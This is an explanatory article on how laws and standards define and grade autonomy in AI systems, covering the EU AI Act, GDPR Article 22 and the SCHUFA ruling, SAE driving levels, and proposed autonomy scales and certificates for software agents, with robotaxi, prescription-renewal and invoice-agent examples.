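# Regulating autonomy in AI systems: definitions, residual risk and oversight

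## What it means for an AI system to act on its own

An autonomous AI system carries out a task without a person approving each step. Some of these systems drive taxis. Others handle requests to renew prescriptions, trade on financial markets, or do office work using a browser and a set of passwords. Societies have usually controlled dangerous work by controlling the people who do it. Drivers need a licence, for example, and in the United States only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs. When software takes over the work, there is no licence holder in the old sense, so regulators have to decide what to require of the software, the company that makes it and the company that uses it.

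Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement or intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, describe a range from systems in which a person operates every function by hand to those that run "without any human involvement or intervention, i.e. fully autonomously". Even a fully autonomous system has limits. A driverless taxi, for example, keeps to the streets its operator has chosen. Statutes differ on how independent a system must be to count as autonomous.

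### Automation, autonomy, capability and adaptiveness

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed procedure. When someone presses the button for the fourth floor, an ordinary lift closes its doors, runs its motor and stops level with the landing, in the same way every time and with no attendant watching. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), as quoted by C4ISRNET (2016), defines autonomy as a matter of delegation, in which someone hands over a decision and authorises action within set boundaries. A system whose rules "permit no deviations" is only automated. If autonomy depended only on the absence of people, a lift would have a great deal of it, which many would find odd. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction based on how the software works. It requires an AI system to infer how to produce its outputs, and it excludes programs that only execute rules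 people wrote. A lift with a traditional controller is therefore not an AI system, however long it runs unattended.

Standards bodies and advisers have defined autonomy both very loosely and very strictly. In 2012 the same American board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had described it as the automation of a particular function within programmed limits. The board added that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. The Bavarian research institute bidt, which quotes this definition, observes that it contradicts several others in which people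 fix the goal beforehand. It would also seem to exclude a driverless taxi, since the passenger picks the destination and the company picks the streets it can use.

Defining autonomy as acting without people has a large advantage for regulation, because an outsider can check whether a system meets the definition. An inspector can find out whether somebody approves each action, watches a screen or has a stop button. Two competent engineers may never agree on whether a program truly "decides" anything. BSI (2024), the British standards body, takes the practical approach in its vocabulary for the future-flight industry, defining autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control, with more automation as one way of moving along it.

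Autonomy is also distinct from capability, which is how hard a task the system can do. A strong language model that only drafts letters is very capable, but it has little autonomy because its user reads each draft and chooses whether to send it. The lift is the reverse, with little capability and a lot of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, bases its framework on this distinction and treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make an agent that scores highest on benchmarks consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends partly on the tools a system has. An agent with only a calculator can do little damage even if it works unsupervised all day, but it could do much more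 with a browser and a payment account.

There is some evidence of a gap between capability and autonomy in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users must approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions, although both groups had the same product. Still, capability and autonomy tend to rise together, because people choose to delegate more to a system that performs well. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

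Adaptiveness means that a system changes its behaviour by learning while in use, so the same input may produce a different result next month. The European Commission treats it as separate from autonomy and says a system can be AI under the Act without it. A spam filter that keeps learning from what its owner marks as junk is adaptive and nearly harmless. A taxi whose software stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it could be fully autonomous without being adaptive. Regulators care about the difference because an adaptive system can change after it is tested, which makes the test results out of date. A manufacturer's update does this too, but someone decides on that change and can repeat the tests first.

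### Three cases

The robotaxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, are the clearest example of a system that acts on its own. In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in three more cities, bringing the number where it offers "fully autonomous trips" to 14, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The phrase means that no human specialist sits behind the wheel, as Waymo's *From the road* (2026) explains. The service still covers only part of each city, a limitation that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) says critics are keen to point out.

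The prescription case comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic has run a pilot since January 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes how the system handles a request. The patient confirms their identity on a website. A chatbot then asks about their prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If nothing seems wrong, the software can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service.

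Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah is designed to have three phases. In phase one, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The company would check a sample of 10% of cases in phase two and sample at random in phase three. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. One of the founders told the outlet that doctors remained in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". The remark illustrates the difference between capability and autonomy. Moving to phase two would take the doctor out of nine in ten cases, even if the software became no better at judging renewals.

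An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through many steps, with tools such as a browser, code or payments. Suppose a company gives an agent the passwords to its email and accounting system and allows it to make payments. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with orders, pays the ones that match without anyone checking the payments first, and writes to suppliers about the rest.

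Agents with unrestricted control over a company's money appear to have been unusual up to early 2026, when Anthropic analysed almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field, including finance, made up more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, though a payment to a fraudster is the sort of action that is hard to reverse. Claude classified the calls, so these figures are a model's estimates.

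### Hazard, risk and operational domain

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures. For example, Doctronic's list of renewable drugs includes blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The hazard here is a blood thinner taken by someone whose condition has changed since the last visit.

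Suppose, for illustration, that one renewal in 10,000 goes to a patient with a new ulcer, and that one such patient in 20 then bleeds seriously. The probability of a serious bleed is 1/10,000 × 1/20, or one in 200,000 renewals. If the protective measures, which are the chatbot's questions and the referral to a doctor, catch nine of every ten such patients, the residual risk is one serious bleed in two million renewals. The risk to any single patient is tiny, but about ten people would bleed seriously over 20 million renewals.

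Leaving the system switched off also carries risk. Utah's stated reason for its pilot is that delays cause patients to miss their medicine, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Waymo similarly compares its cars with human drivers, and reports that they are involved in 94% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse over comparable driving. Even at face value, that figure leaves six such crashes for every hundred that human drivers would have had. Measuring this residual risk doesn't determine the acceptable risk, which is how much residual risk a society should permit.

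Any estimate of this kind holds only for the conditions it was based on. The operational domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, patients, tasks) that the developer designed the system for and that the rules allow it to work in. The taxi's domain includes a mapped area. Doctronic's domain is roughly 190 drugs, in renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, for patients who already have a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment. Unless somebody writes a similar list for the invoice agent, its domain is in effect everything its passwords give it access to.

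The domain in which a system operates can also change. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the expansion took place within a single week in October. In Utah, the list of drugs whose prescriptions AI may renew has shrunk in places, with one for irregular heartbeats removed after safety concerns. The state's wider experiment has grown, however. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that another company's AI may now write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. A good record in the old domain is some evidence of how a system will perform in the new one, but a crash rate from dry, wide streets provides little evidence of how safely a car will drive in snow.

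### Where the law can step in

Most of the legal duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Waymo and Doctronic are both provider and deployer. With the invoice agent, one firm may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may give the agent its passwords. Each can then blame the others when money goes missing. Much product law also depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for it.

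Lawmakers can step in before a system goes on sale, while it is in service, or after it has hurt someone. Only approval before sale can prevent harm before anyone is exposed to the risk, but the regulator has to judge from trials and promises. Utah admitted Doctronic through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules under agreed conditions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals before admitting it. As of July 2026, the only publication about the technology was a paper by the company's own scientists. In it, the system's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations, but Utah had not approved the system for diagnosis.

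Once an AI system is in use, regulators can monitor how it performs instead of relying on forecasts. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may require changes if it sees a risk. About three months in, the office had heard of no serious safety incident, but it had received a report from outside specialists who deliberately attacked the system and found possible weaknesses. But much of the monitoring data comes from the company being monitored. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion piece in JAMA Health Forum, criticized the lack of plans for an independent evaluation in March, though Fierce Healthcare later reported that the state had started an independent review.

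Liability rules determine who must pay after harm occurs. They don't require anyone to predict failures, so they can cover ones that no regulator thought of, but they depend on the victim being able to show what went wrong and the defendant being unable to shift the blame. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, though a court might not enforce that disclaimer.

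For all three cases, regulators face the same questions:

1. What counts as fully autonomous? Utah announced an "autonomous AI" in January, and seven months later doctors were still authorising every renewal.
2. Can any policy eliminate the risk of such a system, or only reduce it?
3. Who is in a position to check? Anthropic could see agents on its own platform placing cryptocurrency trades, but it could not tell whether the trades were real, or whether a person at the customer's end reviewed them.

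## How laws define autonomy and full autonomy

Two general EU laws deal with systems that act without people, for different purposes. Under the AI Act, autonomy helps determine whether a program counts as AI. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, the test is whether a machine alone made a particular decision about somebody. A system can easily meet one test and fail the other.

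### The EU AI Act

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of ...". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says varying levels of autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability "to operate without human intervention".

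The EU AI Act sets a low threshold for autonomy. According to the European Commission, the wording excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that waits for someone to type in data still meets the threshold if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A chatbot that drafts letters therefore meets it, even if its user reads every draft. An ordinary lift arguably does too, and falls outside the Act only because people wrote all its rules. However, the Commission also says that a system's autonomy comes from its capacity to infer, which would mean that the lift has none.

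These guidelines first appeared in February 2025, and the formal version followed in July. The European Commission has promised to update them as new cases arise (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

Full autonomy is one end of the Commission's range, but the Act has no class of fully autonomous AI and attaches no legal consequence to full autonomy. Its duties depend on other categories: prohibited practices (Article 5), high-risk systems (Article 6), systems that must be transparent to users (Article 50) and general-purpose models (Chapter V). Before adding new uses to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how autonomous a system is and whether a person can override it (Article 7). The human oversight required by Article 14 also depends partly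 on the system's autonomy.

### The OECD and ISO/IEC definitions

The EU's definition of an AI system closely follows the revised one that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) approved in November 2023. The OECD text includes autonomy in a separate sentence, as something that varies between AI systems. The EU moved it into the list of features that make something an AI system.

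The OECD's *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024) defines autonomy as the degree to which a system "can learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. Under this definition, a spam filter that teaches itself gains some autonomy by doing so, whereas the EU would class this learning as adaptiveness. Because someone always delegates the work at some point, full autonomy can't mean that no person was ever involved.

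Under the stricter ISO/IEC vocabulary, a system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", not "autonomous". A robotaxi is therefore only automated, even if it is fully autonomous in the Commission's sense. Anyone signing a contract for an "autonomous" system should check which vocabulary the contract uses.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A company may still fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where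 the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR doesn't depend on the technique. Suppose a lender's staff write a fixed table of points for income, age and debts, and a spreadsheet adds them up and refuses every applicant who scores below 50. The spreadsheet isn't AI under the AI Act, but it makes solely automated decisions under the GDPR. A robotaxi does use AI and makes thousands of choices an hour with nobody at the wheel, yet the GDPR's Article 22 barely applies to it, because braking for a cyclist is not a decision about her based on her personal data. Article 22 could apply if the taxi company's software automatically banned a passenger.

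The leading case on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions on contracts.

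In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice rejected the defence that only the bank, and not the credit agency SCHUFA, makes a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank made a decision, applicants would lose protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was produced. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

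The court treated the agency's scoring as the decision, rather than the bank employee's act of following the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. It seems to follow that the same score could be a decision when the agency sells it to a bank that nearly always follows it, but only information when a lender weighs it against several other factors. SCHUFA could not tell which by inspecting its own software. The court found the reliance in this case sufficient because refusal was nearly certain after a poor score, but it did not say how much less would be enough.

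In February 2025 the court built on this in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, but it did not change the test for a solely automated decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

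Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, warns that this change could make automated decisions easier to justify. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording, but EDRi's assessment reports that the compromise text drops the change. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and that Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. Article 22 keeps its present wording until the two sides agree on a text.

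### State laws in the United States

Some American state laws define AI, while others define automated decisions. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD but leaves out autonomy. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models includes it, describing a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". It is hard to think of a product that would count as AI in one state but not the other because of this difference.

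Definitions of automated decisions matter more. California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person's involvement counts only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, had a lower threshold. It covered any output that assisted in an important decision and could alter the result, however carefully a person then considered it.

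### Four hard cases

An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees whether or not anyone is at home. It acts without people but falls outside the AI Act. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up and plans the heating accordingly would probably be an AI system. The European Commission excludes systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A thermostat that did only this would fall outside the Act, even though it would use data and make predictions.

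The Commission's guidelines distinguish a recommendation, which people will evaluate, from a decision, which takes effect without human intervention. They add that a recommendation becomes a decision if it is applied automatically. They don't mention the case where a person is formally in the loop but approves every recommendation without reading it. For example, a bank employee might click "approve" on 2,000 software loan recommendations in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds.

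Data protection law deals with this clerk more directly. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. California's regulations lead to the same result because the clerk reviews nothing. If the software relies on a credit score bought from another company, the SCHUFA judgment may also apply to the score itself.

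It is harder to prove that the clerk reads nothing, because a careful reviewer's log might also show about 2,000 approvals a day. If the software is right 99% of the time, an attentive clerk would overrule it in about 20 cases a day, and a careless one in none. An outsider could detect the difference over a week or two, but only if the software does make mistakes that the clerk could spot from the file. Speed is better evidence, since nobody can assess a loan application in 14 seconds. Inserting some deliberately wrong recommendations would be better still. The same doubt could arise over Doctronic's first phase in Utah, where what the doctors add depends on whether they actually consider each renewal before they authorise it.

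The company with the invoice agent has a screen that shows each payment and a button that halts them all, but the staff have gone home. The design includes human oversight. Under the guidelines, people can be involved indirectly, through automated controls that let them delegate or supervise. Under Article 22, however, the button is irrelevant if nobody took part in the decision. British law on self-driving vehicles also considers whether anyone is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings so that they can step in immediately, rather than whether controls exist.

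Suppose a manager tells an agent on Monday to pay all invoices that match an order and to chase suppliers about the rest, then doesn't look at it again until the following Monday. Somebody starts every system, so "without any human involvement" only works as a definition when it applies to a stretch of time or a single action. The manager was involved in the instruction but in none of the 500 payments that followed. The US military's definition of an autonomous weapon avoids this problem by considering only what the weapon can do once someone has activated it. Article 22 avoids it by treating each decision separately. It protects only natural persons, so a company whose invoice the agent rejects has no claim under it, while a freelancer who loses a month's income might.

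### What a definition can turn on

These cases are classified differently depending on whether a definition is based on how a system is designed, how people actually use it, or whether anyone could intervene. In the table, "no" means the system counts as acting without people by that criterion.

| Case | Does the design require a person? | Does a person take part in practice? | Could a person intervene? |
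|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Clerk who approves unread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unwatched stop button | No | No | Yes, if someone were there |
| Agent left for a week | No | Only at the start | Yes, if someone can reach it |

A regulator can apply a test based on design, like the one in the AI Act, before anyone buys the product, and the provider gets one answer for all its customers. But such a test would treat the clerk's software as under human control, and a provider could add an approval step to avoid rules on full autonomy, knowing that customers would click through it. Many products also have no single design in this respect. In Claude Code, for example, users can switch off the approval step.

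A test based on actual use covers the clerk and the unwatched button, but it makes a product's classification uncertain. The same product may be fully autonomous at one bank and closely supervised at another, or may go from supervised to autonomous within a week. The provider can't know this in advance, and a regulator has to study logs and working habits to find out. This kind of test fits rules for deployers much better than rules for providers.

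Whether a human can intervene is the easiest criterion to check, but also the easiest to meet. If a stop button were enough, hardly any system would count as fully autonomous, since nearly all of them have one. The test also doesn't account for speed, and a stop button is of little use against a payment that goes through in a second. The best argument for the test is that it identifies the most worrying systems, those that nobody could stop. The ability to intervene therefore makes sense as a minimum requirement, but a definition of full autonomy based on it alone leaves out almost everything that people worry about.

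### Is the EU definition too broad?

Lawyers at the firm Linklaters think the AI Act's reference to autonomy does little to distinguish AI systems from other software. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, they complain that the term seems to come from philosophy and has no technical meaning in the Act. They point out that most programs run by themselves once written, and that Microsoft does not have to intervene when someone types an article in Word. They add that the requirement of "varying levels" of autonomy makes the definition even less clear, because it is uncertain what level would be too low. They also object that the Commission counts expert systems as autonomous, although some only apply fixed rules.

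This criticism seems right if we consider only autonomy. A word processor can meet the autonomy condition, so the definition has to rely on the requirement to infer to separate AI from other software.

The EU AI Act's broad definition of AI can be defended on the ground that it only determines which systems the Act covers, while the risk classes determine which requirements apply to them. The European Commission writes that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Linklaters lawyers largely accept this defence. They call the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and expect that most systems in its heavily regulated categories will obviously be AI, so borderline cases should rarely matter in practice. A broad definition also has an advantage which they don't discuss, in that a provider can't escape the Act by arguing that its product isn't independent enough.

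The reply answers the complaint about breadth, but it means that the Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list, and would normally stay there even if a recruiter read every file. Paying invoices is not on the list, so an agent that spends a company's money unsupervised for a week would not face the high-risk duties, although the model inside it might fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

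## Scales that grade autonomy by level

A yes-or-no definition can put a chatbot that drafts letters in the same class as a driverless taxi. That may be enough to settle which products a law covers, but it doesn't help anyone decide how closely to supervise each one. Engineers faced this problem decades before lawmakers did. They had traditionally given each task either to a person or to a machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Researchers then became interested in intermediate levels, where the person keeps part of the work, because operators who stay involved understand the situation better.

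### From undersea robots to cars

The best-known early scale was for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, but nobody could build a robot that would work on the seabed by itself, so designers had to decide how much of the job to give to a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person.

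Regulators are more familiar with the scale for cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, issued the first version in 2014. The scale has six levels, based on how a driving feature divides the work between the person and the system.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over on failure? | Limited domain? |
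|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to drive | Yes |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | No |

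At level 3 the person can stop watching the road, for example in a motorway traffic jam, but must drive again when the system signals. At level 4 the person can sleep. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system brings the car to a safe stop, perhaps by pulling onto the hard shoulder.

A level 4 car needs no human driver inside its domain, and a level 5 car needs none on any road or in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage in that region of the world. A level 5 car may therefore still have to wait out a white-out snowstorm. Waymo's taxis fit level 4 because they keep to a mapped area, yet the company calls their trips "fully autonomous", so the phrase alone does not establish where a car can drive itself. In explaining why J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", SAE International notes that some people use it only for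 level 5, while some American state laws apply it to roughly everything from level 3 up.

J3016 expressly rejects reading its level numbers as a ranking of difficulty or danger. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, and they are much easier to build than a level 3 car that can handle open roads in bad weather. The division of work and the operational domain are separate matters, but J3016 "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. An accurate description of a level 3 or level 4 feature therefore has to include its domain.

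Manufacturers assign the levels themselves, based on how they designed the feature. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. If the person in a level 3 car falls asleep, the feature stays at level 3, and that person still counts as ready to take over. J3016 thus shares the weakness of other definitions based on design. A regulator who attaches duties to a level has to rely largely on the manufacturer's own claim about the level.

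### A scale for software agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, grades an agent by the role its user plays. The essay follows one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through five levels:

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does the searching. The agent suggests queries, or summarises a page on request.
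2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent agree on a plan and split the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work. The user comments and asks for changes, but may have no way to take control.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off for an important action.
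5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off, but can't redirect it.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

The model, tools and environment stay the same at all five levels, which fits the essay's view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. That view is convincing when a developer makes an agent less autonomous, but less so when a developer makes it more autonomous, because a weak agent at level 5 will fail at most hard tasks. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, treats capability as an upper limit on the autonomy a company should consider allowing, which seems more accurate than treating the two as fully independent.

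The essay also counts another AI agent as a possible user. An agent that waits for an order before every step is at level 1, even if the orders come from a second agent and no person is involved. This makes sense for engineers designing teams of agents, but a regulator who wants to know whether a human is in control would have to grade the whole team, since the level of one member could be misleading.

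### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit organisation or a company, should certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. It resembles a safety case but covers how the agent involves its user, not whether the agent is safe. The body would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or a better argument.

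Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool, such as one for editing a database, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it. Minor changes could go through a quicker review. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before deciding to work with the agent.

The essay suggests finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate.

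The result depends heavily on the success rate required to pass. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 95% with approvals is at level 5 if the pass mark is 60%, and at level 4 if it is 90%. The test also mixes capability back into the measure of autonomy. A mediocre agent might pass only with a lot of advice and be rated level 3, even though it runs unsupervised by default and its customers will leave it that way. If a certificate is supposed to set a ceiling on autonomy, understating the level is the dangerous kind of error. It would be better to test separately what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

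User settings also make autonomy harder to certify. Claude Code's users can switch off its approval step, so a certificate would presumably have to reflect the tool's most autonomous setting. It would then give little information about how a cautious customer uses the tool.

### The same agent at the same level

Suppose the company with the invoice agent sets it up in two ways. In the first, the agent can read invoices and orders, and it posts a note on an internal page when they don't match. In the second, it can also pay the invoices. Nobody approves its steps in either version, and the staff can only read the logs or switch it off. Both versions are at level 5 of the user-role scale.

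If the agent handles 500 invoices a week and gets 1% wrong, the first version posts five wrong notes, which may waste an hour of somebody's time, and the second sends five wrong payments. An attacker who tricks the first version with a fake invoice gets a misleading note onto the page, but the same trick gets money from the second version.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) address this by adding a second scale, for agency, to the five user roles. An agent at level 1 can only reason about the text it receives. An agent at level 3 can read outside sources, one at level 4 can make changes that are easy to undo, and one at level 5 can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The two invoice agents now score 3 and 5 for agency. If the company makes the level 5 agent hold payments in a queue until the next morning, its agency falls to 4 while its autonomy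 stays the same. The queue reduces the danger only if somebody checks it before the money goes out.

The user-role scale can still describe autonomy despite this example, but the level alone doesn't measure danger. Feng, McDonald and Zhang themselves distinguish autonomy from agency, and their certificates would record an agent's tools.

Besides access, a single number can hide whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where programmers can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. For example, a manager's approval may make a bad payment less likely without making the money easier to recover.

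Running time matters because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step job without a mistake about 90% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. An agent that runs for weeks may also act between jobs. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) therefore scores behaviour during idle periods separately from behaviour during a task started by a user.

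An agent's speed matters relative to how quickly its supervisor can respond. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a fault and reach the off switch, an agent that makes one payment a minute will have made ten payments by then, and an agent that makes ten a second will have made 6,000. The supervisor is an observer with an off switch in both cases, but can prevent most of the damage only with the slower agent.

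The broader an agent's task, the harder it is to test the agent beforehand. A company can try an invoice agent on a few thousand old invoices and get a fair idea of how it will behave, but it can't do the same for an agent that handles whatever arrives in the office inbox, because it doesn't know what will arrive.

### One scale or several dimensions

The main argument for levels is that people use them. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation adopted J3016's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has its own levels. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) argues that software agents need a similar shared vocabulary. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates from conversations and surveys that most organisations using agents have no formal way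 to classify the agents' autonomy.

Rules can also attach duties to levels. On the six-level scale that Reavis sketches, a business owner could approve an agent that asks before each action, but an agent that works broadly on its own would need a senior executive's signature. The company might review the first agent once a year and the second every week. Zheng and colleagues chose five levels partly because few people would follow a scheme that needed a specialist to apply it, and ExxonMobil's reviews involve lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers.

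Agents, however, are still graded on several different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two of them. On one, level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". On the other, which grades by the user's role, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. Mitchell and colleagues and Adewumi and colleagues have proposed further scales. The invoice agent with payment rights is at level 5 by user role, but probably at level 3 or 4 for Reavis, who reserves level 5 for systems that set their own goals. A contract that limits a supplier to "level 4 agents" could therefore permit or forbid this agent, depending on the scale used.

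A low autonomy level can reflect a dangerous defect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran computer commands and managed files by themselves. They appeared to reach only level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. Most people would want to supervise an agent more closely if it lacked that ability, but rules that add duties as the level rises would impose fewer duties in this case.

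Criticism of autonomy levels predates today's AI agents. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many military studies of levels and called them "counter-productive" because they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The board also objected to the assumption that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. An operator might control a drone throughout its work over the target, then let it fly home by itself. The board wanted designers to decide who does what in each phase of a mission and at each level of command.

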